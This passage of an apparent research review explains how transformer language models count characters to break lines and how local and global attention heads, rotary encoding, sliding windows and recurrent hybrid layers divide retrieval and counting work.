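Boundary heads compare this stored width with the current count. In the residual stream, the directions for a count and an equal width are only weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 (1 would mean the same direction). A boundary head's query and key matrices transform these directions so that the similarity reaches almost 1, and a count best matches a slightly larger width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

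A boundary head therefore attends strongly to the newline when the current line is almost as long as the line before that newline. This works at any line width because the attention score depends on the difference between the character count and the line width.

A single boundary head leaves some ambiguity about how many characters remain. For example, one head's output was similar with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. The model resolves this with sets of about three boundary heads in several layers, and each head in a set has a different offset. One head's output changes most between 0 and 10 characters remaining and again between 15 and 20, another's between 10 and 20, and a third's between 5 and 15. Their sum forms an evenly spaced curve, and two dimensions capture 92 percent of its variation. This curve needs fewer dimensions than the character count does, probably because it covers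 a much smaller range.

Boundary heads are global in that they can select a newline by its content, wherever it is in the text. But the longest lines tested had 150 characters, or about 33 tokens, so the study shows only that the heads work over roughly that distance.

Near the end of the network, the model combines the number of characters remaining in the line with the number the next word needs. It represents the two quantities in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. Before "aluminum", 8 characters remain and the word needs 10, so the model breaks the line. Before "continent," in the second line of the Gettysburg Address, 11 characters remain and the word needs 11, so it just fits.

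Gurnee and colleagues tested a boundary of this kind on real text. It distinguished newlines from other tokens with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the remaining error comes from the model's prediction of the next word. The model doesn't seem to shift probability to the newline from every word that would be too long to fit. Gurnee and colleagues found that its predictions at the end of a line were quite different from its predictions for the same text without newlines.

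The model also uses these quantities after a line break. Some features represent how much space the previous line left unused, which rules out any next word short enough to have fit there. The first line of the Gettysburg Address leaves six characters unused, so the second line can't start with a short word like "and".

### Interventions and a visual illusion

To test whether the model uses the curved count, Gurnee and colleagues removed the count's main dimensions from an early layer. The model's predictions got much worse only where the next token was a newline. For comparison, they also removed random dimensions.

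They also replaced the count directly. At the end of the "aluminum" prompt, they subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the average vector for another count c:

h(new) = h − mean(42) + mean(c)

The researchers changed the character count in three adjacent early layers at the last two tokens, "also" and "called". They gave "also" a count six lower than "called" to keep the two consistent. Changing only the six main dimensions was enough to control whether the model broke the line. The same two kinds of intervention worked on the two-dimensional curve for characters remaining.

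Some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one also attend to the string @@. In records of changes to program code, this string marks a place where the count of a line's length may need to restart. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues inserted @@ into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the line. The insertion drew some of the heads' attention to @@ and disrupted the prediction of a newline. The researchers compare this with optical illusions in which arrowheads at the ends of a line make it look longer or shorter.

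The effect depends on the characters inserted. Most of the 180 two-character strings lowered the probability of a newline only moderately from its original 0.79, and the newline usually remained the most likely token. A few strings lowered it much more, mostly ones that occur in code or as separators, such as >> and ||. Strings that drew more attention away from the newlines generally had a larger effect.

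The illusion also affected the model when it had to choose the shorter of two texts. This fits the idea that @@ can act as a new starting point for measuring length. The evidence about the heads is weaker because it rests on a correlation, and an unusual string could disturb other parts of the model too. The attention patterns Gurnee and colleagues show run from one newline to the previous one, so inserting @@ may distort the stored line width as well as the current count.

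### A running count or a fresh calculation?

The first layer has to calculate the count from scratch at every token, because no position contains a count yet and its heads can use only the newline and the tokens themselves. This calculation already gives an R² of 0.93. The model therefore recomputes the count at each token, but it starts from the last newline instead of the beginning of the text.

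The second layer can reuse results from the first, because a head that attends to an earlier token can read that token's estimated count as well as its length. How much this reuse contributes is unclear, since the second-layer heads also read the token lengths again. The model can't be passing a count from token to token along the whole line, because that would take about 33 layers for a line of 150 characters and the estimate is already good after two.

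The substitution experiment shows that later layers use the count at the end of the prompt. It measures only the next prediction, so it doesn't settle how much the model reuses earlier counts. One could test for a running count by changing the count at a token in the middle of a line and checking whether the counts at later tokens change too. In the small transformers of Grant and colleagues, a comparable swap had almost no effect on later responses. In Haiku, positional features at both "also" and "called" influenced the newline, so the model may use the previous token's count as well as the current one.

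By contrast, the model computes the line width once per line, stores it at the newline and retrieves it at later tokens. Haiku thus recomputes the current count, refines earlier estimates and retrieves the stored line width.

Much earlier, in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015), Karpathy, Johnson and Li found individual LSTM cells that tracked line length. Their recurrent networks read one character at a time, so a cell could keep a running count and reset it at each newline, without needing to know how long a token is.

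Gurnee and colleagues don't know how Haiku combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one width. It might use the longest line or give more weight to recent lines, and these two methods can give different answers. In the Gettysburg example, the longest line gives the correct width of 40, while the average of the four lines is 37.5. They also didn't study how the model handles uncertainty about its count, text whose width changes, words made of several tokens, or cases where words of different lengths could come next.

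### The same count in open models

Haiku's weights are private, so researchers outside Anthropic can't examine its heads. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (Sinii and Balagansky, 2026) looked for the same count in models with public weights. The researchers wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model predicted a newline where one belonged. Gemma-2 models scored 71 to 78 percent. Qwen3 models scored 61 to 68 percent, except the smallest, which scored 39 percent. GPT-2 models scored 12 to 20 percent.

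Size doesn't explain the difference. Pythia-410m, with 410 million parameters, scored 63.8 percent, while the much larger GPT-2-XL scored 19.7 percent. Sinii and Balagansky suggest that the training data matter more, especially the amount of wrapped text, but they didn't test this.

They also trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the count. The table gives the layer where the probe did best, its R² there, and how much of the variation among the average vectors lies in three dimensions.

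| Model | Best layer | R² | Variation in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.49 | 98.2% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% |

Most of these models have a helix like Haiku's, with some differences. Sinii and Balagansky stress that the count is never clearest in the first two layers, whereas Gurnee and colleagues found it very early in Haiku. Three dimensions capture most of the variation in these models' curves, compared with six for Haiku's. A curve with fewer dimensions distinguishes nearby counts less sharply, so Haiku may count more precisely. A probe on Haiku reached an R² of 0.985 after two layers, higher than for any of these models at any depth. The texts may also explain some of the differences,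 because Sinii and Balagansky used a single line width and Gurnee and colleagues used many.

A probe's accuracy is only a rough guide to how well a model breaks lines. The probe on Pythia-160m had an R² of 0.74, but the model predicted only 36 percent of newlines correctly. The probe on Gemma-3-4B had an R² of 0.49, yet every model in the Gemma-3 family predicted at least 64 percent correctly. A model may represent the count but use it poorly, or it may use a count that is hard to recover with a linear probe. Sinii and Balagansky did not intervene on the count or examine individual heads.

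Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, added causal tests on Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the three main dimensions of the count at layer 5 sharply increased the model's line-breaking error, while removing three random dimensions had little effect. They then trained two modified versions of the model, one to produce correct line breaks and the other only to match the shape of its count to an ideal helix. Both versions were trained on lines of up to 150 characters and tested on lines of up to 300.

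| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Fit to an ideal helix (R²) | Average error in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 13.5 |
| Trained on line breaks | 0.73 | 4.6 |
| Trained on the helix | 0.93 | 7.3 |
| Original, with the helix from either trained version inserted | – | 12.9 |

Training only the shape of the count nearly halved the error, which is good evidence that the count matters for line breaking. But a neater helix can't be the main reason, because training on line breaks reduced the error most while hardly changing the helix, and inserting the improved helix into the original model barely helped. Both kinds of training must also have changed something else, possibly the estimate of the line width. The original model's estimate was off by an average of 32.9 characters when it had seen only one to three earlier lines, and training on line breaks reduced this to 6.8.

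The substitution in Haiku doesn't conflict with this result, because Gurnee and colleagues inserted a different count, while Todd and colleagues inserted a cleaner version of the same count.

Boundary heads also have a counterpart in an open model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked the model to write sentences with a given number of words and a given last word. Three heads in layer 18 read the target length from the prompt. One is most active early in the sentence, another in the middle and the third at the end, and their combined output is largest just before the target length.

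The same heads also work when the model has to infer the length. Dunefsky and colleagues gave it a prompt with two random strings of equal length and had it predict where a third would end. They replaced the activations at the closing marks of the first two strings with those from a prompt with shorter strings. If the original strings had 40 characters and the replacements came from 20-character strings, the model ended the third string after about 20 characters. This shows more directly than the Haiku experiments that a model can store a length at a landmark and use it later.

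As in Haiku, the target lengths and current positions lie on aligned curves with ringing. Dunefsky and colleagues also found that the heads are active near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells. Two of the three authors had worked on the Haiku study, so this replication is not fully independent, and it covers only the comparison with a target length. None of these three studies tested whether open models count with heads whose attention switches from the last newline to a window of recent tokens.

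### How the count forms during training

In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari followed a small transformer as it learned to break lines in synthetic text. The ability appeared fairly suddenly, as the model's activations began to arrange the counts in order along a curve. Removing the dimensions that would later hold the count had no effect early in training, but it hurt newline prediction more and more as the curve took shape. Grant and colleagues' GRUs also came to match a simple counting program more closely at about the same time as their accuracy improved.

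Chaudhari explains the sudden transition as an escape from a saddle point, a region where the loss is nearly flat but falls in a few directions. During the transition, the attention weights changed along only a few directions, and the loss briefly curved downwards along one of them, as this explanation predicts. Starting from smaller weights made the transition slower. All the lines in this text had the same width, so the model could learn the limit once and did not need to store a width at each newline or compare the count with it.

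## Local and global attention in large language models

Line breaking depends on only a few of Haiku's heads, so it doesn't show what the rest of a language model's heads do. Other researchers have sorted all the heads in a model by their behaviour, then either switched off one group or stopped it from attending to distant text. Further evidence comes from models in which most layers have a local window or a recurrent state and only a few layers are global.

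### Heads that copy from distant text

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid one sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and asked a question that only the needle answers. At each token of the answer, an attention head counts as copying if the token it attends to most is in the needle and matches the token the model is producing. The head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that it copies. Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and called a head a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1.

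In Llama, Mistral, Yi and Qwen models, only 3 to 6 percent of heads passed this threshold, and 45 to 73 percent scored zero. Switching off the 50 top-scoring heads, about 5 percent of the total, brought every model's needle score below 50 out of 100, while switching off 50 random heads did much less damage. Without their strongest retrieval heads, models reproduced only parts of the needle, for example the advice to eat a sandwich but not the name of the park to eat it in. With more heads off, they gave made-up answers.

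The retrieval score detects only literal copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the score can miss heads that retrieve information the model then paraphrases, and that heads selected for copying in one domain are less useful in others.

The set of active heads also changes from token to token. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B used about 13 retrieval heads at a typical step, but 238 of its 1,024 heads at some point. Of the heads active at either of two consecutive steps, only 28 percent on average were active at both. Switching off the heads active at each step hurt retrieval far more than switching off the same number of heads with the best average scores. This comparison favours the active heads, because a head counts as active only if it is attending to the right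 token at that step.

Other heads partly made up for the loss. Once five or more active heads were switched off, between 4.5 and 7 of the 20 heads with the best average scores started copying at steps where they had been inactive. Accuracy still fell from 100 percent to zero as the number of heads switched off rose to 20.

### Heads that need only recent tokens

A head that never copies from a needle may still use distant text in some other way. Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DuoAttention*, tested directly which heads can do without it. They gave each head a gate α between 0 and 1 and mixed two versions of its output:

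output = α · (attention to all tokens) + (1 − α) · (attention to the first and most recent tokens)

Xiao and colleagues froze the model and trained only the gate on each attention head, using long texts that contained ten 32-word passkeys for the model to repeat at the end. The training penalised large gates and any change in the model's final-layer vectors while it repeated the passkeys, so a gate stayed high only if restricting its head changed the output. Heads with high gates kept full attention. The rest, called streaming heads, kept only the first tokens, which serve as attention sinks, and the latest tokens (64 and 256 respectively in the long-text tests).

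When only 25 percent of its heads kept full attention, Llama-2-7B performed about as well as before on most long-text tasks. Llama-3-8B needed 50 percent, probably because its heads share keys and values in groups of four. One gate controls each group, so if one head relies on distant text, all four keep full attention. Restricting the retrieval heads instead of the streaming heads severely damaged passkey recall.

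The loss on short tasks was also small. Restricting half the heads in Llama-3-70B lowered its score from 79.38 to 79.35 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and from 47.9 to 47.1 percent on a programming test. Another method that used the same amount of memory but restricted every head scored 77.5 percent on MMLU and 5.6 percent on the programming test.

These shares are much larger than the 3 to 6 percent that Wu and colleagues found, because a head can affect the output without copying tokens. Xiao and colleagues also found that training gates worked better than choosing heads by their attention patterns. Training the gates on ordinary text worked less well than training them to repeat passkeys, since nearby words are enough to predict most tokens. Which heads keep full attention therefore depends on the training task. A head that counted items across a long text would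 have kept full attention only if it also helped to repeat passkeys.

### Gathering locally and aggregating globally

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, found pairs of heads that divide retrieval between them. They started with MMLU, where a model has to give the letter of the right answer. They removed layers from the end of Llama-3.1-8B as long as its score held up, which left 18 of 32. They then kept only one head in each of the last two remaining layers.

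The earlier of the two heads is a gather head. At the line break after each answer option, it attends to that option's tokens and stores a summary of them there. The later one, an aggregate head, attends from the end of the prompt to these line breaks and gives the most weight to the one after the correct option. With both heads, the pruned model scored 66.3 percent on MMLU. Without either one, it scored about 25 percent, the same as guessing, while its score on other tests of knowledge stayed at 39 percent.

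As in induction, a local step prepares information that a global step can find. But the gather head's reach varies with the length of the option, so it isn't local in the sense of attending a fixed number of tokens back.

The same two heads matter less in the full model than in the pruned one, because pruning removed other heads that could do some of the same work. When Bick and colleagues tested the full model on looking up one of 20 keys in a list, its accuracy fell from 85.6 to 76 percent without the gather head and to 62 percent without the aggregate head.

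Bick and colleagues also looked for these heads in recurrent models. A state-space model's output at each token is a weighted sum of earlier inputs, so its weights can serve as an attention pattern. They identified the heads that mattered most for looking up keys, then switched off more and more of them in six full models, two from each of the Llama, Llamba and Zamba2 families. Llamba is a recurrent model based on Mamba-2, and Zamba2 is a hybrid of Mamba-2 layers and a few attention layers. In Zamba2, they switched off only attention heads. The table shows results for the larger model of each family.

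| Model | Heads off | MMLU before | MMLU after | Knowledge before | Knowledge after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 68.1% | 38.1% | 68.5% | 64.8% |
| Llamba-8B | 30 | 60.7% | 58.1% | 69.1% | 68.2% |
| Zamba2-7B | 60 | 65.1% | 36.2% | 70.6% | 66.5% |

Twenty heads are about 2 percent of Llama's total. Llamba's MMLU score fell only slightly, which suggests that the model spreads retrieval over many weaker heads. But the heads removed from Llamba contributed to its predictions, because without them its perplexity on a test of predicting a passage's last word rose by 82 percent.

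The recurrent models' weights are smoother than a transformer's, so their aggregate heads pick up unwanted information from neighbouring tokens. In another experiment, Bick and colleagues trained a recurrent replacement for each layer of Llama separately and combined them into one model. It scored 33 percent on MMLU, compared with 67 percent for Llama. Restoring a single aggregate head from Llama raised the score to 44 percent, and restoring that head's whole layer raised it to 50 percent. Restoring any other layer helped little or lowered the score.

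At about the same time, Arora and colleagues found that transformers and Mamba retrieve information in different ways. Bick and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results to that study's use of small models and artificial tasks. The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Arora and colleagues found a local step followed by retrieval in Mamba too when they looked inside its layers.

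*Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) used the finding to build hybrid models. It kept a transformer's gather and aggregate heads and replaced the others with recurrent heads. This preserved performance with far fewer attention heads than earlier hybrids used. The models had fewer than 3 billion parameters, and a few of the recurrent heads still affected retrieval.

### How rotary encoding supports both kinds of head

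A head that finds the previous token has to attend by position, whatever the tokens are, while a head that finds a matching token anywhere in the text has to ignore position. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* how rotary encoding (RoPE) makes both possible in one model. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair at its own speed. In the standard version, the fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian.

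Suppose all keys are the same and the query is a copy of the key, rotated back by one token. For a pair that turns by g radians per token, the score at a distance of r tokens is then proportional to

cos(g(r − 1))

At the fastest speed, the score is 1 for the previous token, 0.54 for the current token and the token two back, and −0.99 for the token four back, but it rises again to 0.96 at seven tokens back. The next fastest pair in Gemma 7B turns by 0.93 radians per token and gives only 0.76 at that distance, so combining several fast pairs makes the previous token stand out. At the slowest speed, the score is still 0.995 at a distance of 1,000 tokens, so a slow pair can compare content almost regardless of distance.

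Gemma 7B seems to have learned this arrangement. Its first layer contains one head that attends to the previous token and another that attends to the current token, and both depend on the fastest pairs. Most other heads rely mainly on slow pairs. One head apparently uses both kinds. It attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, using fast pairs for the position, and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-sequence token, using slow pairs.

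Barbero and colleagues proved that a head without position encoding cannot always single out the previous token, because repeated tokens have identical keys. They also showed that even slowly rotating pairs eventually become misaligned as the distance between tokens grows. Over 128,000 tokens, a pair that turns by 1/10,000 of a radian per token makes about two full turns. They suggest that Llama 3 uses slower rotations for this reason.

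Training two-billion-parameter models without rotating the slowest quarter of the pairs lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text slightly, from 4.463 to 4.441. Leaving the fastest quarter unrotated instead also lowered it, to 4.459. Perplexity on that text is therefore weak evidence about whether the fastest pairs are necessary.

Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) later measured these roles in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* by swapping blocks of text. A head is positional if its attention stays at the same positions after the swap, and symbolic if its attention follows the text that moved. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2 and Llama 3 models, symbolic heads used slow rotations and positional heads used moderately fast ones. They also trained small one-head models and found that limiting the available rotation speeds determined which kind of task the models could learn.

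They also proved that a head can be fully positional and fully symbolic on the same text only if it attends uniformly. Some heads in the language models came close to this, and those heads used the fastest rotations. A transformer needs uniform attention to count by proportions, but the test involved matching 256 names with colours, so it doesn't show whether these heads count anything.

The best rotation speeds depend on how far a head has to attend. *AdaRoPE* (2026) trained a one-head transformer on retrieval within windows of different widths and found that it did much better with learned speeds than with fixed ones.

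### Layers with a fixed window

Many open models restrict whole layers to a window instead of letting each head learn its range. In Olmo 3, three of every four layers attend only to the latest 4,096 tokens, and the fourth attends to the full context. Some models use much shorter windows. *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) finds that a context of 128 tokens works best in the image-processing part of a model and notes that GPT-OSS and MiMo-V2-Flash use the same window size.

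*INTRA* (2026) tested how much the few global layers contribute. It limited attention in 28 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers to a window of 576 tokens plus attention sinks, then varied the other four layers, using the same training budget for each version. The table gives each version's average score on needle tests, where 1 is perfect.

| Attention in the other four layers | Needle score |
|---|---|
| Window | 0.028 |
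| Selected blocks from the whole text | 0.923 |
| Full attention | 1.000 |

Wider local windows did not replace the global layers. With windows of 4,096 tokens in all 32 layers, the model's score for retrieving the needle was perfect on texts of 4,000 tokens but only 0.111 on texts of 32,000. The needle was still within reach, since eight such layers are enough to relay information across 32,000 tokens. One likely reason for the failure is that the tokens in between have to relay the needle before the question shows that it matters. In a global layer, the question's tokens can attend directly to the needle.

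Models can often reason well without global attention to everything they have written. *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (2026) compared several sliding windows with full attention on AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems. A window of 8,192 tokens scored 35.8 percent and full attention scored 34.2 percent. A window of 2,048 tokens scored 27.7 percent, and its answers were 2.5 times as long on average. The model may have had to redo steps that had left the window.

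These results don't show that windows let a model compute more. Li and Cotterell's theorem about combining local and global heads assumes no position encoding, and their theory favours a window of one token, far narrower than any of the windows in these results.

The gains in speed and memory are much clearer. At 128,000 tokens, the model with a window of 2,048 tokens produced 8,737 tokens per second, compared with 448 for full attention. DuoAttention was originally designed to save memory. In a text of 100,000 tokens, a streaming head stores keys and values for only 320.

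### Recurrent layers instead of windows

Recurrent layers save even more memory, and some can also do things that attention can't. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill and colleagues replaced Olmo 3's windowed layers with Gated DeltaNet, so three recurrent layers alternate with one global attention layer. At the size used in Olmo 3, a windowed layer stores about 16 megabytes per text and a Gated DeltaNet layer about 1. The two seven-billion-parameter models are otherwise closely matched, with minor differences in dimensions and training.

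Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35 percent fewer training tokens. By the end of training, its average loss on 11 collections of text was 2.14 (a perplexity of about 8.5), compared with 2.17 (about 8.8) for Olmo 3. In smaller runs with identical data, the hybrid also learned more from each token, but the projected gap in loss at large training budgets is statistically uncertain.

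The next table gives percentage scores on the long-text test RULER. Merrill and colleagues prepared the models for long texts by either adjusting the rotary encoding or, in the hybrid only, removing it.

| Text length | Olmo 3, adjusted | Olmo Hybrid, adjusted | Olmo Hybrid, removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 95.8 | 92.8 | 92.2 |
| 8,000 | 89.3 | 91.3 | 89.8 |
| 16,000 | 83.2 | 90.0 | 88.4 |
| 32,000 | 78.9 | 84.7 | 86.2 |
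| 64,000 | 70.9 | 76.9 | 85.0 |

At 4,000 tokens, Olmo 3's windows cover the whole text, so every layer effectively has full attention, and it beats the hybrid. On longer texts, a window keeps an exact record of recent tokens and loses the rest, whereas a recurrent state keeps a compressed record of everything. The hybrid's 6-point lead at 64,000 tokens is a fairer comparison than its 14-point lead, which also reflects the removal of rotary encoding, a change with no counterpart in Olmo 3.

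Merrill and colleagues then trained small models on a task that combines tracking with recall. For example, a program defines a list of bits, 0 1 1 0, and sets a = 2 and b = 0, with positions numbered from 0. The bit at position a is 1. If the program swaps a and b, the bit at position a is 0. In the full task, a long series of swaps shuffles five such variables.

The task combines long series of swaps, which are hard for transformers, with long lists, which are hard for recurrent networks. A hybrid can track the swaps in its recurrent layers and then look up the bit with attention. It can also look up all five bits with attention first and then shuffle them in its recurrent layers, so the layers can come in either order.

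The trained hybrid stayed almost perfectly accurate as the lists and the series of swaps grew, while the transformer and the purely recurrent model got worse. On recall alone, the recurrent model scored 83.2 percent with 64 bits and 67.6 percent with 128, when guessing would score 50 percent. Without negative eigenvalues, the hybrid lost its advantage and scored 57.0 percent on the combined task after 128 swaps. Qwen3.5 uses the same ratio of recurrent to attention layers but doesn't have negative eigenvalues, so it probably doesn't have this advantage.

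### What attention and recurrence carry in a hybrid

In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had hybrid models read a text, then kept only the attention cache (the keys and values of earlier tokens) or only the recurrent state before asking a question. They tested Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, which runs attention and Mamba in parallel.

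With only the attention cache, the models kept 64 to 98 percent of their accuracy at looking up a value or an item in a list, but they scored zero with only the recurrent state, even on short lists. By contrast, they followed instructions to answer in a particular language 70 to 80 percent of the time with only the recurrent state and about 1 percent of the time with only the cache. A model told to answer in French could still name French as the requested language when it had only the cache, but it answered in English.

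Erasing one memory puts a model in a state that did not occur in training, which could explain some of these failures. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the attention cache from one text with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99 percent of cases, the answer contained the value from the first text, in the language requested in the second. This is stronger evidence than erasing a memory provides, because both memories came from ordinary texts.

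The recurrent state did retain some information about content. After a list containing "sunflower" and "moonlight", models with only the recurrent state often misidentified "sunlight" as a list item. This error was rare when only one of the word's two parts had appeared. The state seems to preserve parts of words without a reliable record of which parts belonged together.

The division between recurrence and attention is less clear when whole layers are removed. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) switched off either the 18 recurrent layers or the 6 attention layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B. The model's MMLU score fell from 48.9 percent to 25.0 without recurrence and 21.4 without attention, both close to guessing, and its score on school mathematics problems fell to zero in both cases. The two studies are compatible because switching off a layer also stops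 it from processing the question, while Afendulev and colleagues changed only what the model carried over from the earlier text. Both kinds of layer are necessary for ordinary processing, even if they carry different information forward.

### Evidence on counting

Most of these experiments test retrieval. In a needle test, the model has to find one item, and in a multiple-choice question it has to pick one of four. The swaps in *Olmo Hybrid* test how well a model tracks changes, which is closer to keeping a running count but still a different task.

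The study of hidden records by Shan and colleagues tests counting directly. To find the heads involved, they scored each head by

M · E / N

where M is the share of the head's attention that falls on the records, N is the number of records and E is the effective number of records the head covers. A head that puts half its attention on records and divides it equally among five out of ten scores 0.5 × 5/10 = 0.25. The best 32 heads in Qwen3-8B, fewer than 3 percent of its total, covered 81 percent of the records on average. These are the heads whose removal changed Qwen's answer by more than half of the true count.

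Shan and colleagues also traced the layers at which information moves from the records to later positions. They replaced the records with ordinary text, then restored the original activations at those positions one layer at a time. Restoring the first layer reduced the error by about half of the true count. Restoring a layer past layer 23 of Qwen or layer 18 of Gemma 4 had almost no effect, because later positions had already received most of the information needed. Counting resembles gathering and aggregating because the model first forms a representation at each record and later collects them. But the global step has to cover many records at once, while an aggregate head mainly selects one.

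Spreading attention over the items is not enough for a correct count. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) found that five Llama and Qwen models spread their attention over a list about as much when they failed to count a repeated word as when they succeeded in an easier condition. The measurements are averaged over all layers, so they could hide differences in a few important heads.

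In models that process images, counting can also involve a small share of heads. *Counting Circuits* (2026) swapped the outputs of individual heads between images with different numbers of dots and found that 43 of 784 heads (5.5 percent) clearly affected the answer. According to the paper, backup heads make it impractical to isolate the complete mechanism.

There is less evidence on local heads. Haiku's line-breaking heads use the last newline as a sink and otherwise attend to recent tokens. DuoAttention's streaming heads could probably do the same, since a line of 150 characters fits within their window of 256 recent tokens, but Xiao and colleagues did not test this. Gemma 4 has both local and global layers, so it would be a good model for comparing their roles in counting. However, Shan and colleagues ranked only the heads in its global layers, so their results don't show what the local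 ones contribute.
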